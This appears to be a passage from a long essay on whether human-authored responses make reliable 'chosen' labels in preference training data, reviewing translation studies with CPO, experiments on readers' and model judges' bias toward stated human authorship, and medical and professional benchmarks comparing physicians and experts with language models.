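The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a dataset that gives the same human-written sentences in many languages. GPT-4 and ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, translated 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then rated each machine translation and each human reference by comparing it with the source sentence. The table gives the share of sentences for which the machine translation scored higher than the reference.

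| | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| **Into English:** ALMA | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| **Into English:** GPT-4 | 79.4% | 54.3% |
| **From English:** ALMA | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| **From English:** GPT-4 | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Ties count for neither side, so the human win rate is at most the share of sentences the model doesn't win. If KIWI-XXL's scores are right, labeling the human translation as better than GPT-4's would be correct for at most 21% of sentences translated into English. By XCOMET's scores, the same label could be correct for up to 65% of sentences when the comparison is with ALMA's translations from English.

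Xu and colleagues give an example of two machine translations that they judge better than the human reference. The source is a Chinese sentence reporting that someone named Martelly has joined Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, or CEP, for the fifth time in four years. The English reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", leaves out the council's full name, which both machine translations include.

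The omission stems from how FLORES-200 was made. Its sentences come from English texts, and translators produced the other versions, so the English "reference" is the original and the Chinese "source" is a translation of it. The English sentence meant that Haiti was on its fifth electoral council under President Michel Martelly. The Chinese translator spelled out the council's name and apparently misunderstood the rest. GPT-4 then translated the Chinese quite faithfully, including the mistake.

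Only the lower half of the table compares machine translations with human ones, and there the machine translation outscored the human one less than half the time. The upper half doesn't show machines beating human translators, because nobody translated those references into English. It is still evidence against the authorship label, because a model learning to translate from Chinese would be trained to treat the English sentence about Martelly as the best translation of a Chinese sentence that means something else. As with the news highlights, a competent person wrote the text for a different purpose.

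### Choosing the best and rejecting the worst

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to make the reference compete with the machine translations. They prepare the training data in three steps:

1. For each source sentence, collect three translations: the human reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's.
2. Score all three with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and average the two scores.
3. Mark the highest-scoring translation as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discard the third.

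ALMA then trains on these pairs with a method called *contrastive preference optimization*, or CPO. Its loss is a modified version of the one for DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) + \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\Big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the frozen copy of the starting model. Leaving out the copy saves memory and computing time. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translation, which keeps the model close to the better translations.

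The worst of three competent translations is often still good, with a small fault such as a missing phrase. Xu and colleagues wanted rejected translations like this because they teach the model to correct small faults. When they replaced the rejected translations with damaged copies of the chosen ones, made by deleting and swapping words at random, the average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. Deliberately damaging a response makes its label more reliable, as with Xia and colleagues' flawed rewrites, but the model may learn less from such pairs.

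On a separate set of test sentences, CPO raised ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English from 82.66 to 85.74, above both the human references (83.47) and GPT-4 (83.83). Translation into English improved less, from 81.50 to 82.43, and stayed just behind GPT-4. Training used only about 22,000 pairs and adjusted parameters amounting to 0.1% of the model's size.

However, the improvement depended on the training loss as well as on comparing the candidate translations. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen translations gave a score of 82.42 for translation from English, and DPO on the same pairs gave 82.07, both slightly below ALMA's starting score.

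### How developers select responses now

*InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same selection rule outside translation, to train a model that writes search queries for documents. For each document, it scores the relevance of three queries: an existing one, one from a large teacher model, and one from the smaller model being trained. The smaller model then trains on the best and worst of the three with CPO.

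Some developers now compare only model-written responses. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a training stage in which the developers' strongest models write several responses to each request. A judging model compares every pair using a checklist that includes factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and the developers fine-tune their model on the ranked results.

Others start from existing datasets and replace part of them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers looked at the original responses in each source to decide what to replace. For most sources, they had a model write new reasoning and a new final answer. They kept a sample only if it scored five out of five on all five quality measures.

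Model-written responses can be repetitive, so developers may also need to filter them for variety. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) filters synthetic conversations by their five-word sequences, which reduces stock phrases and makes the data more diverse. Like the quality scores, this filter can be applied without knowing who wrote the text.

### What comparisons cost

Defenders of the authorship label can reply that comparisons take a lot of human time, while labelling existing human responses takes no extra work. Nakano and colleagues' comparisons took about ten minutes each, because readers had to check claims against references. At that speed, the 50,000 pairs in the first round of self-play fine-tuning would take more than 8,300 hours. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours to build their training set.

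The objection is strongest for text that a developer already owns, because writing new human responses takes time. Nakano and colleagues' demonstrations took about 15 minutes each, so producing one human answer for an authorship label took longer than comparing two of the model's answers.

A comparison also has to be more accurate than the label it replaces, or the money is wasted. We can estimate how accurate readers are from how often they agree. Suppose that each of two readers picks the better response with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

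$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time when judging the final models, which gives an accuracy of $a \approx 0.84$ for one reading. On this rough estimate, one paid reading is more accurate than an authorship label unless the human response wins more than 84% of the decided pairs. None of the Reddit posters, contractors or freelance writers in these experiments came close to that win rate. Adding readers raises the threshold. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

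Defenders of authorship labels could test their writers with 200 blind comparisons, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If the labels passed, critics would have little reason to object to them, because the labels would then be based on a comparison.

### Whether the metric favours machine text

Automatic scoring, as in Xu and colleagues' method, is much cheaper than paying readers. But a scoring model may favor machine-written text. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o usually ranked machine imitations above the *New Yorker* originals. In the translation study, the same two models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, provided the evidence against the human references, selected the training pairs, and graded the trained model.

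GPT-4's translations into English beat the references 79% of the time according to KIWI-XXL and 54% of the time according to XCOMET. Ties may account for part of the difference, but a developer would get very different estimates of label accuracy from the two metrics.

As one check for bias, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the training pairs with only one of the metrics and trained ALMA again. The results hardly changed. For translation from English, ALMA scored 93.97 on XCOMET when trained on pairs selected with KIWI-XXL alone, and 94.09 with XCOMET alone. Scores also rose on BLEURT, a metric from a different family. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned one metric's quirks, but a preference for machine text shared by all the metrics would produce the same pattern.

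They also argue that a model can't easily score higher on a metric without really improving, because supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the same data didn't consistently raise the scores. This argument is weaker, because another method might exploit a bias that these two didn't.

Their most direct evidence is a blind test in which four bilingual readers scored translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. The translations came from the original ALMA and a version trained with CPO. The CPO version averaged 5.16 and the original 4.86. The CPO version won 37.5% of the comparisons and the original 22.2%, with 40.3% tied.

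So readers could see the improvement, and CPO had done more than raise its own metrics. But both translations in each comparison came from a machine. A metric could score human references too low and still rank GPT-4's and ALMA's translations well enough for training on those rankings to help. Bilingual readers would have to compare the references with machine translations, without knowing which was which, to find out whether the low scores were accurate.

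## The case that human authorship matters apart from the text

Some people think readers have good reason to care who wrote a response as well as how good its words are, whereas defenders and critics of the authorship label both assume that only the quality of the words matters. If readers do have good reason to care about authorship, a label that favours the human response could correctly mark which response is worth more, even when the model's is better written.

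When someone who was ill writes "I was afraid every night" in a memoir, the sentence tells the reader about something that happened to a person. If a model produced the sentence, there was no illness, and a reader who wanted to know what the illness was like learns nothing from it. Effort can matter too, since part of the value of a condolence letter is that somebody took the trouble to write it. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people disliked it when a sender seemed to have used AI to write a consoling email, even though humans had written all the emails.

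Readers also use their beliefs about an author to interpret a text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), a preprint on an experiment with Queneau's exercises, reviews some of the evidence. People found the same metaphors more meaningful, and understood them faster, when they thought a famous poet rather than a computer program had written them. They also understood satirical stories better when they knew what the author intended. A well-known opposing tradition in literary theory, which includes Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author", holds that authorship should be irrelevant to interpretation.

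We can write the claim about value as an inequality. Let $q(y)$ be the quality of the words in a response $y$, and let $a_H$ and $a_M$ be the value that a human author and a model author add to whatever they write. The human response $y_H$ is worth more than the model's response $y_M$ when

$$a_H - a_M > q(y_M) - q(y_H).$$

Blind comparisons estimate the right-hand side. To estimate the left-hand side, researchers keep the words the same and change the stated source.

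### Same words, different stated source

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In most of them, people read a story or poem by ChatGPT and rated it. The researchers told some readers that an AI model had written it and others that "a participant in a prior study" had. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers were told that an AI had written the text, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

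The researchers tried many ways to shrink this effect. They changed the narrator's point of view, replaced the human characters with animals, aliens or robots, had people first read an article about AI's emotional abilities, and gave the AI a name and a picture. Some of these changes seemed to matter in one experiment, but none did so reliably. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint by the same three researchers, who later withdrew it, had reported no meaningful effect for short stories and a negative one for emotional poems.

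Their last experiment used five human-written stories that had won the *Writer's Digest* competition. Telling readers that AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points. Telling them that a person had written it with AI lowered its appeal by almost as much, 0.390 points.

Raj and colleagues think texts labeled as AI-written appealed less to readers because they seemed less authentic. Readers who were told that AI had written a text also rated it as less authentic, and once the analysis allowed for those ratings, the difference in appeal mostly disappeared. According to *The authenticity penalty*, an account of the research for publishers, the combined effect was −0.327, of which −0.292, or nearly nine-tenths, ran through perceived authenticity. But the same people gave both ratings, and someone who disapproves of AI might mark a story down on every question. The experiments varied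 the stated source but not perceived authenticity, so they can't establish that one rating caused the other.

They also can't show whether readers lowered their ratings for AI or raised them for humans. The title of *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* suggests the former, but every reader was told of some source, so there were no ratings without a stated source to compare with.

Zhang and Gosline's earlier experiment did include a neutral rating. Ten professional writers from a large consulting firm and GPT-4 wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer, and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling, all under 100 words. Some texts came from a person or the model alone. For others, one produced the final version after seeing the other's draft. One group of readers rated the texts without any mention of humans or AI, and another was told the true source of each.

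Readers rated a text higher when they knew that a professional had written it without AI, but knowing that AI had written it or helped made no difference. So Zhang and Gosline call the effect "human favoritism". They also checked whether the writers' credentials had impressed readers. A third group learned that the texts came from industry professionals and a state-of-the-art model, but not which source had produced each text. This group gave no higher ratings than the group that knew nothing about the sources.

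Readers might well punish AI in one setting and only reward humans in another, since advertising differs greatly from poetry and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023. Both make $a_H - a_M$ larger, so it doesn't matter for the inequality which they do. In both sets of experiments, though, a human author who had worked with AI got no more credit than AI alone. If readers value authorship this way, the human responses in a training set have the extra value only if their writers worked without AI.

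### Is the author's effect larger than the text's?

A preference for human authors could still be too small to outweigh a difference in the writing. An experiment has to vary the actual source and the stated source separately to compare the two effects.

*Bot or not*, a preprint by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested how stated authorship affects readers' ratings of short fiction. In the study, 1,498 people each read one story, written by either a human or an AI system. The researchers told half of them that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. The version published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026 had 1,682 participants. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for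 engagement, and telling readers that the author was human raised ratings by about 3%, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). AI stories that readers believed were human received the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

Everyone who rated a story in this study had been told a source, and about half had been told the wrong one, but several news reports described the study as a blind test. Il Foglio calls the readers "unwitting" above an article that correctly explains that each had been told a source. Holloway, in *News Summary*, attributes the higher ratings to people who couldn't tell which story was which and says they guessed the author of the story they rated, but about 900 other people did the guessing in a separate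 part of the study. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, writes that readers preferred the AI stories until they learned who had written them.

The mistake matters because these ratings can't substitute for a blind win rate. The comparison between the stories is still fair, since both kinds were described as human-written equally often. But readers may judge differently when nobody has mentioned AI.

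Other experiments with the same design also found that readers like a story less when they think AI wrote it, but the findings about the text itself differ somewhat. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated* reports that Haoran Chu gave readers similar stories by ChatGPT and a human author, and found that people dislike a story they think AI wrote "whether it was or not". University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* reports that readers enjoyed machine-written stories as much as human ones, but enjoyed either kind more when they believed a human had written it.

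Suppose that when the stated source changes how readers rate a response, the whole change reflects real value. Then the fair test of an authorship label is a comparison in which readers know the true source, because they can take everything they care about into account. The table shows that comparison beside one in which the stated source can't give either side an advantage.

| | Source hidden or balanced | True source stated |
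|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Readers chose the model's text 55.3% of the time | 47.8% |
| Sears and Weisberg | AI stories about 6% higher for quality | About 3% higher, if the two effects simply add |
| Zhang and Gosline | AI texts rated higher | Smaller gap, with AI texts still level or ahead |

Telling readers who really wrote each text helps the human text every time, but never enough to give it a clear win. Even the 47.8% in the experiment with Queneau's exercises is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. So for short texts and readers like these, the value of human authorship doesn't make it a reliable label for quality. It might where the texts are more evenly matched or the reader cares more about the author.

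### Model judges prefer human authors too

Model judges now produce many preference labels, so how they respond to a stated source also matters. Haverals and Martin gave their experiment's comparisons to 13 language models. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time when no source was stated, 29.8% when the true sources were stated, and 64.1% when the sources were swapped. The 34.3-point gap between true and swapped sources is two and a half times the gap for human readers, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction.

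The wording of the labels doesn't explain this. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have swayed the models, so Haverals and Martin tried "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and then "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The pattern stayed the same. In a larger test, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the gap was 25.8 points.

The models also had to explain their choices, and their reasons changed with the stated source. One exercise retells the anecdote in Cockney dialect. The human version spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's mostly adds words like "geezer". With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs, and several praised the human version's phonetic spelling. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and one called the phonetic spelling "caricatured".

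This seems unlikely to reflect respect for what a human author adds, because the models gave opposite descriptions of the same spelling. A model judge that can see who wrote each text may come close to reproducing the authorship label while appearing to compare the texts, so a developer who wants a real comparison should remove any mention of who wrote them.

### Whether readers will pay for a human author

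If authorship is part of a story's value, readers should be willing to give something up for it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this with 654 people and one story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Everyone first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the others were left to believe Brown had.

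The story stopped halfway, as a professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Readers said how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. The researchers then picked an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending for that amount, so readers had an incentive to answer honestly.

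Readers who knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Afterwards, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Their most common reason was that it is more meaningful (81%), and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Within this 36.6%, those who knew about ChatGPT rated the story half a standard deviation lower but offered about the same amount.

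This is some evidence that the lower ratings express an opinion about AI more than a worse experience of reading, but it is weaker than it looks. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The readers were also halfway through a story and may mostly have wanted to know how it ended. They made their offers in private, so they could not use the money to show support for human writers.

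Abel and Johnson compare the market for writing to the market for handmade goods, which sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well. Holloway mentions Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less. That fits a preference for human authors, but buyers may not have known how a book was written, and the books with signs of AI may have been worse.

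### Bias or part of the value?

One view is that any difference in ratings between identical texts must be bias, because changing the author's name doesn't change what the words can do. Il Foglio takes this view, calling it "an aesthetic prejudice" to think a story is worth more because of the life behind it.

The best support for this answer comes from ratings that should depend only on the words. Abel and Johnson's readers found the story more predictable and less atmospheric when they thought ChatGPT had written it, though the text was identical. In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues asked some readers to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. If readers were marking down AI only for lacking something that art needs, the second group should have marked it down less, but the researchers detected no difference. In the experiment with Queneau's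 exercises, people took about 116 seconds to choose without information about authorship and about 90 with it, perhaps because the information made judging easier.

The other answer is that people often judge a text as something a person did, and the same words can be different acts. An apology means more from the person who did the harm than from a stranger who writes the same sentences. Readers who believe they were told a story from someone's life respond sensibly when they treat it as one. If the experimenter lied to them, their belief is false, but that doesn't show their preference is irrational. Il Foglio's conclusion is therefore premature. Under both answers, ratings would change with the stated source, so the change alone can't show which answer is right.

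Who wrote a story can reasonably affect whether readers find it authentic or meaningful, but not whether they judge it coherent. Readers don't seem to keep these questions separate, and their opinion of the author affects how they rate features they could have checked in the text. An overall rating from someone who knows the source therefore mixes a legitimate preference with a mistake, in unknown proportions.

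A clear rule may make people less likely to favour a text because it is labelled human. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and with the labels swapped, only 6 of 33 did, so the human label didn't help it. Models chose it 29% of the time with true labels and 64% with swapped labels, and one model's response wrongly praised it for leaving out the letter. But the human groups were small, and people also didn't favour the supposedly human text in the science fiction exercise, which has no rule to check.

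### A novel and a dosage question

How much authorship matters also depends on why someone is reading. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a small child needs the correct dose. The same dose has the same effect on the child whoever wrote the answer, so $a_H - a_M$ is close to zero, and a reader who rates the answer higher because a human wrote it has misjudged its quality.

The parent may still have good reason to ask who wrote the answer, because most people can't check a dose and a pharmacist is more likely to be right than an anonymous poster. But here the author's identity is evidence about $q$, the quality of the words, and it stops mattering once somebody has checked the dose against a reliable reference. A pharmacist can also ask about the child's other medicines and take responsibility for an error, but the parent has to consult the pharmacist to get those advantages, and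 reading a paragraph that a pharmacist wrote doesn't provide them.

With a novel, there may be nothing equivalent to check. Someone who reads to learn how another person has understood grief wants a person to have written the book, however good the prose is. Other readers only want a good plot. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 62% of participants said that a different author wouldn't have changed what they were willing to pay. So even for fiction, the value of a human author varies from reader to reader, and a single label for every story doesn't reflect this.

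Moral questions fall somewhere between the two. Wharton researchers interviewed in ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) say people are generally comfortable with AI making objective decisions based on data but sceptical of it making ethical ones. Someone asking for advice might reasonably want it from a person who has faced a similar choice, though the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

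In *A moral Turing test* (*PLOS One*), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to read justifications for moral and other choices, guess whether a human or a language model had written each, and say whether they agreed. Participants did not prefer the human justifications overall, and they favoured the models' in particularly hard moral cases. Yet they agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, whatever the true source.

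That may reflect a bias against AI, but nobody told the participants the source, so they may instead have disliked an argument first and then guessed that a machine wrote it. A third factor could also produce both the dislike and the guess. Garcia and colleagues found that the language of costs and benefits, such as counting the lives an action would save, affected both people's guesses and their agreement. An experiment that assigned the stated source at random would separate these explanations.

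Even where a human author adds value, that gives a developer little reason to use an authorship label. Training on a novelist's paragraph changes which words a model is likely to produce, but readers who wanted a human author still won't get one, however closely the model imitates the prose. A defender of the label might reply that experience leaves traces in the writing, such as a detail that only someone who had been there would think to include. A model can learn from such details, but a reader can also find them in the text without knowing who wrote it.

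## Blind comparisons of practical answers and professional work

When someone needs the right dose or a working budget, the author's identity adds little to the value of the answer, so comparing the two texts is enough to show whether the authorship label identifies the better one. The label should also be most reliable on these tasks, because the human writers can be experienced doctors or accountants instead of hired generalists.

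Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and the results range from human experts winning almost every comparison to clearly losing. The outcome depended on which model the experts were compared with and how much effort they had put into their answers.

### Physicians' replies to patients

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer patients' questions that physicians had already answered on a public social media forum. They removed giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence". Three evaluators rated the chatbot's replies higher than the physicians' for both quality and empathy.

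Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, point out some limits of this result. The study's evaluators were also among its authors, and they did not check the replies for factual accuracy. The physicians' replies had a median length of 52 words, against the chatbot's 211, and short notes from busy doctors to strangers are poor evidence of what doctors can write.

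The finding has held up with other readers and newer models. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports a replication in which a large online sample also liked and trusted the chatbot's replies more. When the researchers coded the replies, they found that the chatbot's had more medical information, more validation of the patient's feelings and more encouragement to follow up, and seemed less hurried. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that they were told a physician had written. Sears and Weisberg found the same pattern with short stories.

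*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* covers more recent models. Assessors judged replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas, including empathy and recognising uncertainty. More than 90% of ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable in nine of the ten areas, and GPT-5 reached that level in seven. For replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. The physicians did about as well only in citing references, which GPT-5 also did badly.

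A developer who collected replies from such a forum and marked the physicians' as chosen would probably teach the model to prefer the worse response in most pairs. Their medical degrees don't prevent this, because a qualification shows what someone can write, not how much effort they put into a particular reply.

### Physicians' answers to their colleagues

Krichevsky and colleagues studied physicians who had much better reasons to be careful. The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany advises hospital staff on medicines. Physicians and pharmacists draft each answer, and a senior physician discusses and approves it before it goes out. An answer typically takes 30 minutes to two hours.

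The researchers took 70 consecutive questions from 2023, nearly all about individual patients, and entered them into ChatGPT 3.5. Three evaluators read each question with both answers in random order and chose the better one, with no ties allowed.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found an error in the physicians' answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year of experience | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
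| Resident, 4 years | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23 years | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

An authorship label would have been an almost perfect guide to quality here. ChatGPT's answers were again much longer, with a median of 186 words against 77, so extra length did not persuade readers who were checking the advice.

The comparison was meant to be blind, but the evaluators correctly identified ChatGPT's answer at least 98.6% of the time. Like those in the earlier study, they were also study authors. But bias can't easily explain the errors. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. The physicians' most serious mistakes were omissions, such as failing to mention that combining two drugs increases the risk of bleeding.

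The test conditions were also poor for ChatGPT. The questions were in German and full of unexplained hospital abbreviations, and the researchers gave the model no further instructions. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study of a similar advice service. Its evaluators rated answers from the same version of ChatGPT as equal to or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and those from GPT-4 in 48 of 49. The evaluators weren't independent and knew the source of each answer, so the Danish result is weaker evidence, but it suggests that the near-perfect score in Hannover should not be treated as typical of expert drug advice, even for that model.

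### HealthBench and the value of a physician's edits

Ayers and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could draft replies for physicians to edit. Krichevsky and colleagues were doubtful because finding a chatbot's errors might take longer than writing the answer. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical benchmark that included a test of whether physicians' edits improved a model's answers.

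HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, which OpenAI prepared with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Some come from patients and others from clinicians. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric listing what a good response should do, with points for each item based on its importance. A response's score is the points it earns as a share of the maximum. DHInsights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) describes a model's reply to someone who had found an elderly neighbour unresponsive. It earned 77%, largely for telling the person at once to call the emergency services. A reply about whether a certain medicine prevents viral infections earned 4% because it gave no evidence and did not mention that experts disagree.

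GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, marked which rubric items each HealthBench response satisfied. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with physicians' about as often as physicians' agreed with each other, but no human readers compared the responses, so HealthBench is not a blind comparison by people.

OpenAI asked physicians to write responses to these conversations. Some worked alone, while others could see and improve on responses from OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working alone scored lowest. Those given model responses improved on the ones from September 2024 models, but not on the ones from April 2025 models.

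DHInsights reports instead that physicians' responses beat those of the 2024 models but lost their advantage in 2025. It may be describing responses that physicians edited, since it doesn't separate those from the ones they wrote alone. In both accounts, the physicians' contribution had stopped raising the score by April 2025.

This matters to the defenders' case because an expert's edit is the strongest human response they can offer. By HealthBench's measure, marking the physician's version as better would have been right on average for the 2024 models, but no better than arbitrary for models released about seven months later. A developer who had carefully checked the label in 2024 would have had to check it again with the next model.

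OpenAI acknowledges, however, that doctors don't normally write chat-style responses to medical questions, so HealthBench may suit a chatbot better than a physician. A rubric also gives credit for each point a response covers, and physicians wrote far less than the chatbot in both the forum and Hannover studies. A doctor who gives only the most important advice can lose credit for leaving out several true but minor points.

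### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder version of HealthBench for questions that clinicians ask, and the human writers had better conditions. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, each of the 525 tasks went to a physician in the relevant specialty. The physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet and medical databases, but not AI.

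The scoring changed too. Each item on a rubric carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content, and long responses lose points. If $p_i$ is the value of item $i$, $m_i$ is 1 when the response meets that item and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the response's length in characters, the score is

$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i} \;-\; 1.47 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; L - 2000)}{500}.$$

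A response of 4,000 characters therefore loses about 5.9 points. The penalty reduces the advantage that a model gets from covering everything.

The physicians averaged 43.7, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that adds tools such as a search of medical literature. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, almost the same as the physicians, while Grok 4.2 scored only 36.1. OpenMFM gives the results by type of task:

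| | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

The physicians did worst at writing and documentation, although doctors write notes and letters every day. GPT-5.4 alone did little better, so the clinical product's large lead in that row comes from whatever it adds to the model. That lead doesn't show that doctors write poor notes by their own hospitals' standards.

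The judge was again an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which graded its own responses alongside the physicians'. That may have favoured the model, but the choice of tasks lowered the models' scores. About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI included extra conversations that were difficult for its models. Nobody selected tasks on which physicians had done badly.

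Part of the benchmark comes from physicians' ordinary work with ChatGPT for Clinicians, so it avoids deliberate traps. On typical tasks in this part, the product scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7. On difficult tasks, OpenMFM reports no statistically significant difference. A developer who wanted to use specialists' responses as the chosen responses in preference pairs would do better to start with difficult questions from real practice than with routine ones.

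These averages don't show how accurate an authorship label is. If a model scored 15 points higher on every task, the label would always be wrong. If it scored 40 points higher on 60% of tasks and 22 points lower on the rest, its average lead would be about the same, but the label would be right 40% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two scores on each task.

Newer models have moved further ahead. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional with the same judge and length penalty, and sorted the tasks into five kinds of healthcare work, such as diagnosis and treatment planning. GPT-6 Astra averaged at least 61.4 in every kind and Claude Opus 5.5 at least 58.4, so their overall scores must be at least that high. Both are well above the physicians' 43.7, without a special clinical product. But Qwen3.8 Max, another current model, scored below 43.7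 in all six medical specialties listed. A specialist's answer might still be a reasonable default when the model in training is no stronger than Qwen3.8 Max.

### Physician panels and live consultations

For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from these writers and several models. The panel rated responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, higher than the physicians' responses on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. The physician writers also missed more warning signs and less often asked for information they needed.

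This avoids having a model grade its own work, and the judges were expert readers. But OpenAI doesn't state whether the panel knew who had written each response, so the result can't count as a blind comparison. The company also had an interest in the outcome, as it did with both HealthBench tests.

Physicians did much better in a consultation than in written answers. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares primary care physicians with an "AI co-clinician" that can see, hear and speak. On rubrics written for each case, the physicians scored 85.3 out of 100 and the AI system 68.8. Both scored 91.7 on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), but the physicians led by 93.4 to 80.0 on taking a patient's history and by 86.7 to 66.7 on spotting warning signs.

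OpenAI's panel thought GPT-5.5 Instant did better than physicians at these same tasks, spotting warning signs and asking for missing information, when the replies were written. The difference in models may explain some of the reversal, but the format probably matters too. In a consultation, a doctor can choose each question based on the patient's last answer. A written reply has to cover every possibility at once, which takes a doctor a long time but is easy for a language model. The *InclusionMed* results fit this explanation, since seven of the ten leading models did worst on the part of the rubrics that covers gathering and clarifying information.

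This suggests that what a doctor says during a consultation may be a better source of chosen responses than an essay the same doctor writes for a benchmark. The label would then apply to a single turn of a conversation, such as the doctor's next question.

### GDPval and finished pieces of work

Outside medicine, the most thorough test is OpenAI's *GDPval*, the blind comparison described earlier. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly computer-based occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. The published results use a "gold" subset of 220.

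The human writers were far better qualified than those in the older studies of hired writers. Each had at least four years of experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14. They passed an interview and a quiz, and OpenAI paid them well. Each built a task from their own professional work and supplied the finished product, such as a report, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The work took nearly seven hours on average. Reviewers checked each task about five times on average, and it was revised in response.

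For each task, every model made three attempts. Three graders from the same occupation then compared each attempt with the human expert's work, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that some graders may have recognised the source from its style. For example, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

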